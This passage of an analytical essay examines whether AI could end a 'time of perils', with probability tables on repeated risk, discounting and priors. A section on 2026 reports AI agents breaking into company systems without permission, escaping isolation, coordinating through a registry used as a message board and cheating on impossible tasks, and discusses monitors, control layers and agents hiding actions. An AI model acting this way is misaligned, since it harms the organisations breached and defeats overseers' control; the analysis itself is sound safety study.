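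Nielsen also counts disasters that might kill hundreds of millions of people as existential risks. Most of these would not be existential in Ord's sense, so a world with frequent terrible attacks could still have a fairly low existential risk on that definition.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is compatible with the time-of-perils hypothesis, but if catastrophe is easy to cause, staying safe requires monitoring for threats and limiting what individuals can do for as long as humanity lasts. Nielsen expects a great jump in what one person can do "unless individuals are denied access to the fruits of these systems". People who expect AI to end the danger may have to accept that restriction, and some of them will think the safety isn't worth it.

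### Surviving AI without surviving everything else

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five types. States, other institutions, individuals or AI systems could cause the deaths intentionally, or the deaths could happen without anyone intending them. Humanity has to avoid all five. Even if no AI system ever intended to kill people, a government could still order an obedient one to do so.

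Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), approach the question from the other side and ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
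- **Oversight:** powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The philosophers treat these as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. If every layer has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. They also consider someone they call an "alignment fan", who gives the layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in turn. Multiplying out the figures shows how likely each ending is:

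| Ending | 10% for each layer | Alignment fan | 50% for each layer | 90% for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 9% | 18% | 25% | 9% |
| Alignment | 8.1% | 36% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Oversight | 7.3% | 14.4% | 6.25% | 0.09% |
| AI destroys humanity | 65.6% | 21.6% | 6.25% | 0.01% |

For the time-of-perils hypothesis, the alignment row matters most. On either plateau, there is no powerful AI to protect humanity from engineered pandemics or war. Under oversight, the AI has dangerous goals, so people might get useful work out of it under guard but could hardly trust it to protect them. Even alignment does not guarantee a protector, since that category includes an AI that ignores humanity. Someone who gives every layer a 90% chance of holding should be almost certain that humanity will survive AI, but should put the chance of getting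 a powerful, well-disposed AI below 1%. Greater confidence that AI won't kill everyone can therefore mean less confidence that it will end the danger.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions whether reaching one of these endings would make people safe even from AI. She distinguishes sudden, decisive disasters from harms that accumulate. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for decades without obvious trouble, until the system is so fragile that a modest shock brings it down. In the same way, many moderately capable AI systems, spread through the economy, armies and governments, might slowly weaken the institutions people depend on. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming more powerful, but it would not stop the systems already in use from causing this gradual damage.

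Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time frame already covers slow harms. On their view, if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, then it was powerful enough to destroy humanity, and the case would not count as a technical plateau. This keeps their categories consistent but makes a plateau much harder to recognise, because people could see that AI had stopped improving and still not know for centuries whether they were safe from it.

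Vredenburgh also points out that Cappelen and colleagues' definition of existential risk excludes a future in which people survive but are permanently miserable. They accept this but doubt that such a future is likely, because AI that competed with people for resources strongly enough to reduce them to bare subsistence would probably drive them extinct. That may be true of AI with its own aims, but it is less convincing for a human dictator with obedient AI, who might want subjects.

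The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a better answer to the problem of many dangers, a further ending in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a fifth story. It is close to what Shulman expects, and a population of aligned systems could also work against pandemics and war, which no plateau would do. Cappelen and colleagues argue that humanity gets either everything or nothing from a single superintelligence that has some chance of being aligned. If many systems share the world by bargaining, humanity gets a share of the resources for certain, which cautious people should prefer.

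But the systems might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned systems might also be able to kill everyone easily despite the presence of other systems, and aligning an AI might make it weaker than its rivals. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether one superintelligence or many would be safer.

### Protection for thousands of centuries

A protector that held off every danger for a century would secure only a tiny part of the value of reaching safety, because most of that value lies in the thousands of centuries that follow.

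Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could be so reliable. Most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as a person who must notice a problem or a switch that must work, and small chances of failure add up. They expect AI to help make AI safer, but they also expect new abilities to sometimes appear before people have learned to control them. If each such episode carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, keeping the average risk at 0.01% per century would mean having no more than one episode every 10,000 years.

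Cappelen and colleagues also think that safety tends to undermine itself. If powerful AI were perfectly safe, developers would be tempted to make it more powerful, and perhaps to accept slightly less control in exchange for much more ability. Bans on AI research would face a similar problem. They point out that although accidents have led people to restrict some technologies, no lesson from an accident has yet shaped technology for a thousand years.

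Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc says that countries have conflicting goals but seldom destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, and that people and superintelligent AI might not be. They add that conflict between countries also carries a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years. This is a reason to doubt that a divided world would stay safe for long, with or without AI.

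Their model shows roughly how much optimism the hypothesis needs. Over 3,000 years, a risk of 0.01% per century adds up to about 0.3%. For AI alone to pose no more risk than that, each of the four layers would need about a 77% chance of holding. If each layer has a 50% chance, the total risk is 6.25%, or about 0.2% per century if spread evenly, which is twenty times the 0.01% rate. But the risk may well be spread unevenly, and if nearly all of it comes in the first century, the later risk could be far lower than these averages.

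The same doubt about lasting protection came up in an online discussion of Thorstad's argument. One reader complained that Thorstad had put the main reason for believing in the time of perils in a footnote, then written as if he had refuted the hypothesis. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that the idea of a godlike aligned AI fixing everything forever was "severely unproven", though popular in a few subcultures. The second reader eventually agreed that the idea deserved more than a footnote. "Unproven" is fair, but Shulman's case requires only AI that keeps the remaining risks very small, not a godlike AI that fixes everything. The disagreement is about what could show that AI would keep those risks small.

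A record without catastrophe would take too long to show that the risk was very low. At a steady risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would have a 5% chance of surviving 30,000 centuries. People would therefore need about three million years without a catastrophe before that record alone gave them 95% confidence that the risk was no higher. The long history of *Homo sapiens* supports a low estimate of natural risk, but it is not evidence about the risk in a world full of advanced AI.

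People could get evidence about the protector's safeguards much sooner by staging thousands of mock attacks and counting how many got past each safeguard. Within decades, this might show that each one missed only one attack in a hundred. But tests on this scale could not rule out a rare flaw that several safeguards shared. They could show that a protector was reliable by ordinary standards, but probably not that the risk was below 0.01% per century.

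Defenders can also argue that new dangers will eventually stop appearing. In Cappelen and colleagues' account, periods of danger come from new abilities, and Thorstad himself argues that physical limits and the increasing difficulty of research will eventually slow AI's growth. If technology as a whole levelled off, a civilisation could spend the rest of its history guarding against dangers it already understood. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could reach the same point sooner by halting research. This is the best reason to expect risk to fall and stay low instead of rising and falling forever.

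However, Thorstad's limits don't determine when the levelling off would come. AI that did centuries of research in a few decades might bring it within the perilous century. If it took twenty centuries, at a pessimist's 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

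## Is AI risk faced once or with every new system?

People will keep building new AI systems until technology levels off, and humanity's chance of surviving until then depends on how often it faces the risk from them. Some people expect humanity to face it once, when the first superintelligence appears. Others expect it to recur with every generation of AI.

### State risks and transition risks

The disagreement depends on the distinction between state risks, which last as long as some condition does, and transition risks, which people face once. Bostrom seems to have originated this distinction in *Superintelligence*. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, most natural dangers are state risks, and AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

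Thorstad's Simple Model assumes that existential risk is the same in every century, so it treats all of that risk as state risk. If much of today's risk comes from a single transition, the model overstates the risk in later centuries. By Ord's estimates, getting safely through the arrival of advanced AI would remove the largest part of the risk, though the other human-made risks would remain.

Estimates of risk per century can also make a one-time danger seem to last for thousands of years if nobody knows when it will come. In an online discussion, one writer compared advanced AI to raising the sail on a boat. The crew raises it only once but might fall overboard in the process. Suppose the attempt carries a 50% risk and there is no other danger. The writer gave the attempt a 1 in 3 chance of coming in the next century, a 1 in 4 chance in the century after if it has not come already, then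 1 in 5, and so on. The chance of catastrophe is then about 17% in the next century, 8% in the one after and 5% in the third, and it is still about 0.01% in the hundredth.

Bostrom (2026) still treats AI mainly as a transition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who can expect about 40 more years of life. If superintelligence permanently cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

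This result assumes that humanity faces the risk from AI only once. If later AI systems carried a 1% annual risk of killing everyone, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable launch risk would drop from 97% to about 57%. Bostrom grants in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a gradual process of advances and deployments, but he expects his conclusions to carry over. That seems right if the process ends after a few decades, but wrong if it never ends.

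### The case for a single trial

The environmental economist Talbot Page pointed out that some hazards involve uncertainty about whether the hazard exists at all, unlike the uncertainty in repeated throws of a die. For these hazards "there is only one 'trial'", since the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. One of Thorstad's critics has applied this to AI, arguing that the danger may not persist. If superintelligence is impossible, it will never kill anyone. If it is possible, humanity may survive its arrival.

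Page's point is correct but incomplete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every superintelligence would kill everyone and a 90% chance that none would. Then building ten is no more dangerous than building one.

Less extreme uncertainty has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose it is equally likely that every new system carries a 20% risk and that none carries any. The average risk is 10%, but humanity's chance of surviving ten systems is 55%, well above the 35% that ten independent risks of 10% would give. If humanity did survive all ten, people should be about 90% confident that the systems had been safe all along, and should put the risk from the next one at about 2%. Several of Thorstad's readers made this point about centuries instead of AI systems. One compared it to forecasting a basketball team's season, where a team that was expected to win 30% of its games and wins more than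 half was probably better than the forecasters thought, rather than just lucky.

But this uncertainty does little to support spending on AI risk. Suppose one system arrives each century, and the systems are equally likely to be all dangerous or all safe. If they are dangerous, humanity's future is short, and cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth only 0.1v, as in the Simple Model. If they are safe, there is no risk to cut. Cutting the risk is therefore worth 0.05v on average, even though humanity has an even chance of lasting indefinitely. For it to be worth an astronomical amount, AI has to be dangerous now and safe later in the same possible world.

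A reader of Thorstad's working paper suggested how humanity might face AI risk only once. The reader expected people to create a superhuman AI at some point, which would either wipe humanity out or not. If it did not, the reader found it much harder to imagine a later AI doing so, because humanity would already have an AI able to match the later one, with a head start. This resembles Shulman's argument that aligned AI would block misaligned AI, but it relies on the first system instead of a large population of systems.

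However, an AI that spares humanity might not care to defend it. An AI that did defend humanity would have to keep up with newer systems. If its owners kept it ahead by replacing it with a better one, each replacement would be a new system that might go wrong.

### Why the danger might return

In the discussion of the sail, another participant objected that society has always been moving from one state to another, and asked why this transition should be different. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition too. People survived it and have lived ever since with a danger that rises and falls with international politics. The participant saw no reason why future inventions should not work the same way.

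The writer who proposed the sail agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that most AI risk was different. That is plausible if the main danger is an AI seizing control, because an AI that could seize control but did not want to might leave little room for others to try. It is less plausible if the main danger is people misusing obedient AI, since they could do that for as long as the AI was available. Vredenburgh described harms that accumulate gradually, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts with decisive ones. These gradual harms also depend on how long people use the systems.

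People who worry about AI often say that humanity must succeed on its first critical try, meaning the first time that AI is able to take over the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that if the first such system turns out well, developers might build a more powerful one that could also take over. Humanity would then depend on the new system's motives as well.

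He hopes that people can prevent any single AI from ever having that ability. But they may need other powerful AI systems to keep each one in check, and those systems might be able to take over if they acted together. AI systems might even disempower humanity without cooperating, if enough of them sought power separately within a short time.

Carlsmith also gives some reasons for hope. People have more time to deal with an AI that escapes its developers' control if the next escape comes six months later rather than days later. And people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, because they practise where mistakes do less harm. He thinks much of the worry about AI comes from doubt that such practice would work, since a dangerous system might deliberately behave well in tests.

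The idea of one decisive system also tends to rely on the kind of sudden leap that Thorstad doubts. Ben Garfinkel shares that doubt, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises his criticisms of the classic arguments. If AI improves in many small steps at several companies, no single step need be decisive.

A danger that humanity faces only once may still be followed by others. Bostrom considered the possibility that people will emulate human brains on computers before they build advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, he thought this would probably make the first transition safer, but that it was unclear whether humanity would be safer overall after a second transition, to AI.

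*Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses a simple model of a civilisation that faces N independent threats, each of them once. It assumes complete ignorance about each threat, so that any survival rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving them all is then 2^(−N), which is 50% for one threat and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. A 50% risk from each threat is probably too pessimistic, but the result illustrates how little it helps to face each danger only once if there are many.

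### How repeated risks add up

If the system numbered k carries a risk p_k, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n systems is

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If humanity faces a 10% risk once, its chance of survival is 90%. If it faces an independent 10% risk with each of ten systems, its chance is about 35%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new system, the chance of survival levels off at about 81%. The table adds two cases in which the risk falls more slowly.

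| Risk from each new system | Chance of surviving 10 | Chance of surviving 100 | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% once, then none | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10%, halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, falling by a tenth each time | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |

Humanity has a chance of surviving an endless series of systems only if the risk from each new system falls fast enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite. As with the risk per century in Aschenbrenner's model, falling towards zero is not enough. If the first system carries a 10% risk and the risk halves with each new one, the sum never exceeds 20%.

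Even if the sum of the risks grows without limit, catastrophe may be a long way off. If the risk falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value with successive systems, humanity has about a 24% chance of surviving a million systems. A slow decline in risk may therefore be good enough for a future that is long but finite. The speed of the decline also matters early on. If the risk fell by only 1% with each system, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 29,000.

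These figures assume that one failure has no effect on the next. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify claims that advanced AI is safe, warns against calculating the danger from n AI subsystems as 1 − (1 − p)^n, because developers who notice one failed attempt can tighten control over all similar systems. The danger then depends on whether an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one.

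Suppose that each attempt at a catastrophe has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of alerting the developers, who then remove the danger for good. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, even if attempts would otherwise continue forever. If the developers notice only 5% of attempts, the chance rises to about 17%. Reliable detection can therefore make an endless series of risks more like a single one, but only if everyone who runs such systems removes the danger once it is detected.

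Independence is also a poor assumption when many copies of one model run at once. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, considers a group of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of exceeding its limits, the chance that at least one does so is 63% if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The 1% figure applies when the agents all fail together or not at all. Failure is then rarer but involves all 100 agents, and a larger failure is more likely to be existential.

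### What happened in 2026

By late 2026, there was some evidence of repeated failures, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission during research or tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used an internal software registry as an unauthorised message board, got around their isolation from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security controls or affected their websites.

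At Meta, an outside testing firm mistakenly gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude model had broken into three companies, and Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.

India's cybersecurity agency reported more incidents in October. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) reports that AI companies had told the agency about agents reading confidential records in Indian organisations' live systems. None of the organisations had noticed. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* adds that the agents came from several providers and mostly got in through exposed passwords and permissions.

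These events support the view that risk arises separately at each developer, since similar things went wrong at several companies within months. They provide much less evidence about whether the risk is falling. A company may disclose an incident long after it happens, so the reports published after July do not show that the safeguards laboratories added after July failed. None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe.

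Someone who believes in a single trial can reply that these were rehearsals. One online commenter expects developers to have many attempts at aligning general AI before any system becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity, so the dangerous attempt would be better described as the last one than the first. On that view, small incidents are useful because people can learn from them while recovery is still possible. In at least one case, though, people learned too late to respond as early as they could have. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack could have prompted an earlier response.

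Some evidence suggests that the failures are fixable. Bouke examined 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20, the agent's environment let its forbidden action take effect, often because barriers were weak. In 13, the agent kept going when it could have stopped. Developers' figures imply that agents coordinated outside their limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved.

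Bouke also describes experiments in which simple changes helped a great deal. In one set of 1,800 runs, agents caused effects outside their limits only when someone had weakened the rules and the agents had a chance to break them. In another, letting agents give up on impossible tasks cut cheating from 54% to 9%. That is a larger reduction than the halving that gives humanity an 81% chance in the table, although developers would have to repeat it with each new generation of systems.

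Bouke's model separates the chance that an agent attempts something forbidden from the chance that the attempt works. If an agent makes such an attempt in 10% of cases and barriers stop 99% of the attempts, the overall risk is 0.1%. Stronger barriers can reduce that further without changing the agent's inclinations. But a more capable agent may get past barriers that stopped its predecessor, which could raise the overall risk to 10%. A safeguard that works on today's agents is therefore weaker evidence about a superintelligence than a change in the agents' inclinations would be.

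Some of the danger comes from people with no interest in learning the developers' lessons. Geo News reports that attackers have also used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money, in some cases cutting the time from entry to final damage from days to hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), from December, describes an autonomous AI agent that sought access credentials for the cloud systems of Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but that did not protect two other companies, where related attacks obtained credentials.

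### Whether one guardian could stay ahead

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also make it harder for the first superintelligence to protect everyone. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that gap persists, the first superintelligence would have only a few months before many people, some of them malicious, had systems about as capable as it had been at the start, and no company could withdraw those systems after an accident.

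A four-month lead might be enough if AI improved explosively, since a guardian AI whose abilities grew a thousandfold in that time would be far ahead of its rivals. If abilities doubled about every four months, the guardian would be only one doubling ahead. Its owners might still have far more computing power and could run many more copies, the kind of advantage Shulman expects aligned AI to have. But they would need to keep that advantage while policing a world with many capable AI systems.

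The lag is also an average for today's models, and it could change. Developers of open models might fall behind as training becomes more expensive, or governments might restrict the release of dangerous models. Either change would make a single guardian more plausible, but it would also concentrate power.

### Evidence that could decide between the two views

The most useful thing to track is probably the severity of incidents relative to the capability of the systems. If each generation of AI could do much more damage than the last but did less, that would suggest developers were learning faster than the danger grew. If each generation failed in a new way, or a failure that one company had fixed kept turning up at others, AI would look more like a risk faced again with each new system.

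Humanity's survival depends on the total risk from AI agents, so counting incidents per agent would not be enough. If developers ran ten times as many agents with each generation, and each agent was half as likely to cause serious harm, serious incidents would become five times as common. For the total risk to fall, safety per agent has to improve faster than the number of agents grows.

Evidence that AI risk is faced only once would include a leading system that kept widening its lead over all others and reliably stopped them from causing harm. Targets of attacks catching intruders with their own AI would also support this view. A lead that stayed at four months and continuing undetected break-ins would be evidence against it.

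Researchers do not yet collect the data needed to measure such trends. Of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke examined, only 20 recorded both whether an agent broke its limits and whether it stopped safely, and none reported everything needed to estimate how risk builds up from one attempt to the next. Companies would also have to report the attempts their barriers blocked, because better barriers could reduce successful escapes even if agents were trying just as often.

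A fall in reported incidents could be a bad sign, since agents that had learned to hide their actions would also produce fewer reports. The Indian organisations that learned of the intrusions only from the AI companies had not detected them on their own. Developers could test whether their monitors would miss such actions by staging break-ins and measuring how many the monitors detect.

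## How likely the hypothesis must be to justify giving AI risk priority

No test in the near future could show whether AI will keep existential risk very low, so people deciding now how much to spend on AI risk have to act on a credence. Many defenders of the time-of-perils hypothesis think a modest credence is enough. They argue that even a small chance of a very long and safe future for humanity is so valuable that reducing today's risk should come first. Whether they are right depends on which claim the credence is in and on how people should treat small chances of enormous gains.

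### Why low risks dominate over long periods

Shulman made this argument in the comment that gave his seven reasons for expecting safety. If humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a safe and stable state, its life expectancy is within a factor of two of what it would be if safety were certain. For example, a 50% chance of lasting a billion years gives an average of 500 million years. His opponent's estimate of 8,200 years would require near certainty that humanity will never reach such a state, because even a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years adds 10,000 years to the average.

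Shulman supported this with a result from the economics of climate change. Economists usually treat money received later as worth less than money now, by some percentage for each year of delay. Nobody knows the right percentage for the distant future, because it depends on what investments will earn. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, and someone will receive $1,000 in 200 years. That is worth $137 today at 1% and 6 cents at 5%, which averages about $68. Using the average rate of 3% would give only $2.71. The single rate that gives $68 is about 1.35%, and it gets closer to 1% as the delay grows, because the 5% case soon adds almost nothing to the average.

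Weitzman (1998) concluded in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that people should discount the most distant part of any project at the lowest possible interest rate. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, the British and French governments now use discount rates that decline with time.

Existential risk compounds over the centuries. Suppose the risk is either 10% in every century or 0.01% in every century, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The average risk this century is then about 5%. A steady 5% risk would give humanity a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 centuries, but the chance given this uncertainty is about 49.5%, almost entirely because the risk might be low.

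| Centuries | Survival at 10% | Survival at 0.01% | Average survival | Steady risk with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.99% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% | 67% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99% | 49.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 45% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 37% | 18% | 0.017% |

The possibility of high risk roughly halves humanity's chance of a long future, but this reduction does not compound from century to century. A higher credence in the high risk makes the one-time reduction larger. At 90% credence, humanity still has about a 10% chance of lasting 100 centuries.

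*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, uses the same reasoning. The economist Nicholas Stern put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, suggested was at least ten times too high. Anyone who finds the two estimates equally credible should use a rate much closer to Ng's over long periods. Over 1,000 years the effective rate is 0.045% a year, not far below the simple average of 0.055%. Over 10,000 years it is 0.017%, which is close to Ng's 0.01%.

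Weitzman's result depends on rates being persistent as well as uncertain. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) derives it for interest rates of this kind, where a rate that is low now will probably stay low. If a new coin toss each century decided whether the risk was 10% or 0.01%, humanity would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 centuries, the same as with a steady 5% risk per century. So the result helps someone who already has a reason to think that low risk would last, such as Shulman's stable policies, but it is little help to someone who expects every new technology to change the level of danger.

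The discussion of *The discount rate is not zero*, the post that Shulman was answering, includes another objection, which the economist Christian Gollier raised in 2004. Weitzman averaged what a future sum is worth today, whereas Gollier averaged what a sum invested today would be worth in the future. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about $7 at 1% and about $17,300 at 5%, and the average of about $8,650 corresponds to a rate of 4.6%. Over long periods, Gollier's method therefore gives a rate close to the highest one, while Weitzman's gives a rate close to the lowest. This is a real puzzle about money, but it doesn't apply to survival, because given even odds on two levels of risk, humanity's chance of surviving is the average of its chances at each level.

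### What people could learn from surviving

Each century that humanity survives is evidence that existential risk was low all along, just as surviving several AI systems would be evidence that they were safe. Someone who starts with even odds on a risk of 10% per century and a risk of 0.01% should therefore shift toward the lower figure with each century survived.

| Centuries survived | Credence that the risk is 0.01% | Estimated risk in the next century |
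|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.01% |

Estimated risk falls 500-fold because the survivors have learned that they were probably never in much danger, not because anything in the world has become safer. Even so, the fall looks very much like the end of a time of perils.

In the online discussion of Thorstad's working paper, one reader asked whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the forty-first century, knowing nothing else, would really expect that world to be as dangerous as this one. Another reader replied that the question assumes that humanity survives. People who woke up then would know that humanity had lasted another twenty centuries, which is good evidence of low risk. People deciding what to do today don't have that evidence and may never get it, because today's estimates of the risk may be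 too low.

### Danger now and safety later in the same world

Two people could agree that humanity has a 50% chance of a very long future and still disagree about whether reducing today's risk is worth much.

Suppose the risk in every century, forever, is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01%. The average risk is about 10%, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth seems to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. The future is worth 4v if the risk is high and 9,999v if it is low, or about 5,000v on average. One per cent of 5,000v is 50v, which would be an impressive return.

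The correct answer is 0.1v. The risk stays constant whichever level is correct, so the Simple Model gives 0.1v in both cases, and the average is therefore 0.1v. Multiplying the two averages gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of 500.

It went wrong because nearly all the danger is in one possible world and nearly all the value is in the other. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

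V[X] = f × average of (r × F)

where F is the value of the future if humanity survives to the end of this century, including the value of this century. In the dangerous world, r × F is 0.2 × 5v, which is v. In the safe world it is 0.0001 × 10,000v, which is also v. Multiplying the average of r by the average of F combines the danger of the first world with the long future of the second, although no possible world has both.

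A reader of Thorstad's paper made the same point, crediting a friend. The reader wrote that people who are not careful may "borrow" their reduction in risk from permanently vulnerable worlds and the value of the future from permanently safe ones.

Considering more levels of constant risk does not raise the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, because the Simple Model gives fv at every level and therefore for any mixture of levels. Weitzman's result is right about how long humanity can expect to last, but it does not change this value. An action that removed the same amount of risk in both worlds, instead of the same fraction, could be worth more. Removing 0.005 percentage points, for example, would be worth 0.5v in the safe world and almost nothing in the dangerous one, or 0.25v on average. That exceeds 0.1v, but the value of such an action could never exceed v, because no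 action can remove more risk than there is.

Shulman's claim avoids this mistake if his 50% is the chance that a world now in danger will become safe. The argument needs that kind of credence, and even a small amount can greatly raise the value of reducing risk. If 1% of the credence in the even mixture above moves to a world in which risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, the average risk this century hardly changes, but the value of a 10% cut rises from 0.1v to 1.7v.

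### How much a small credence is worth

The next table shows how much the time-of-perils hypothesis adds, at different credences, to the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%. It assumes two perilous centuries with a 20% risk in each. The last column uses a later risk of 1 in 20 million per century, the rate implied by Ord's even odds over a billion years.

| Credence in the hypothesis | Post-peril risk of 0.01% | Post-peril risk of 0.0001% | Post-peril risk of 1 in 20 million |
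|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80v | 8,000v | 160,000v |
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 32,000v |
| 1% | 1.6v | 160v | 3,200v |
| 0.1% | 0.16v | 16v | 320v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0016v | 0.16v | 3.2v |

A 1% credence in the hypothesis is therefore worth either 1.6v or 160v, depending on whether the post-peril risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. A stated credence is incomplete without a figure for how low the risk would fall.

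Most people would spread their credence over several levels of post-peril risk. Each tenfold fall in that risk makes the future ten times as valuable. If someone thinks each tenfold fall is half as likely as the one before, the lowest risk they consider will contribute most to the future's expected value, even though they think it is the least likely. If they think each fall is one-twentieth as likely as the one before, moderate levels of risk will contribute most. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these ways of assigning credence, and they lead to very different conclusions.

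The credence needed to justify giving AI risk priority also depends on what else the money could do. At $100 for each year of life saved, the cost used in the earlier comparison with pandemic spending, $1 billion given to global health charities would save ten million years of life. A century of human life at today's population is 800 billion years. Suppose $1 billion spent on AI risk would cut this century's existential risk by one part in a million. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, that cut is worth 800,000 years of life, about a twelfth of what the charities would save. The next table shows the credence in the hypothesis at which the two uses would be equally good, again assuming two perilous centuries.

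| Cut in this century's risk from $1 billion | Credence needed, post-peril risk of 0.01% | Credence needed, post-peril risk of 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 10 million | 8% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100 million | 78% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | No credence is enough | 8% |

Someone who strongly doubts the time-of-perils hypothesis could still prefer to fund work on AI risk if the money would be very effective, but if it would not, even a firm believer might do better to fund health care. Nobody knows how much $1 billion would actually reduce AI risk, and that may matter as much as one's credence in the hypothesis.

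Thorstad conceded in the discussion that a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. It would not if every century is worth the same, because even with a post-peril risk of 1 in 20 million, a one in a million credence adds only 0.3v to the value of a 10% cut in risk. The concession holds only if later centuries are worth much more than this one, for example because people have settled other worlds or created digital minds.

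Thorstad also asked which form of the hypothesis people believed. Risk might fall by a factor of 10,000 within 200 years and never rise again, or it might stay low for long periods but sometimes return to today's level. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.01% except in one century out of every hundred, when it returns to 20%. The safe future is then worth about 480v instead of 9,999v, and a 10% cut in today's risk is worth about 8v instead of 160v. He thought that without superintelligent AI the version with occasional returns to high risk was easier to believe, since more dangerous technologies and reckless leaders will follow today's.

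### The dispute over priors

How much credence should someone give the hypothesis before looking at the particular arguments for it? Philosophers call this a prior. Thorstad expected most people's prior to be below one in a million. Under the online summary that Thorstad posted in August 2022, a reader replied that he had compared the hypothesis with nothing in particular, and listed four possible histories of existential risk:

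1. Risk has always been low and is still low.
2. Risk has always been high and will stay high.
3. Risk used to be low, is high now, and will stay high.
4. Risk used to be low, is high now, and will become low again.

Thorstad's argument is about people who think risk is high now and so have already rejected the first history. The second is practically impossible because *Homo sapiens* is well over 1,000 centuries old, and at a 20% risk per century the chance of surviving even 1,000 would be less than 1 in 10^96. That leaves the third and the fourth. The reader saw no reason to think the third much more likely, and wanted strong arguments for it before putting the fourth below 10%, let alone at 1 in 100,000.

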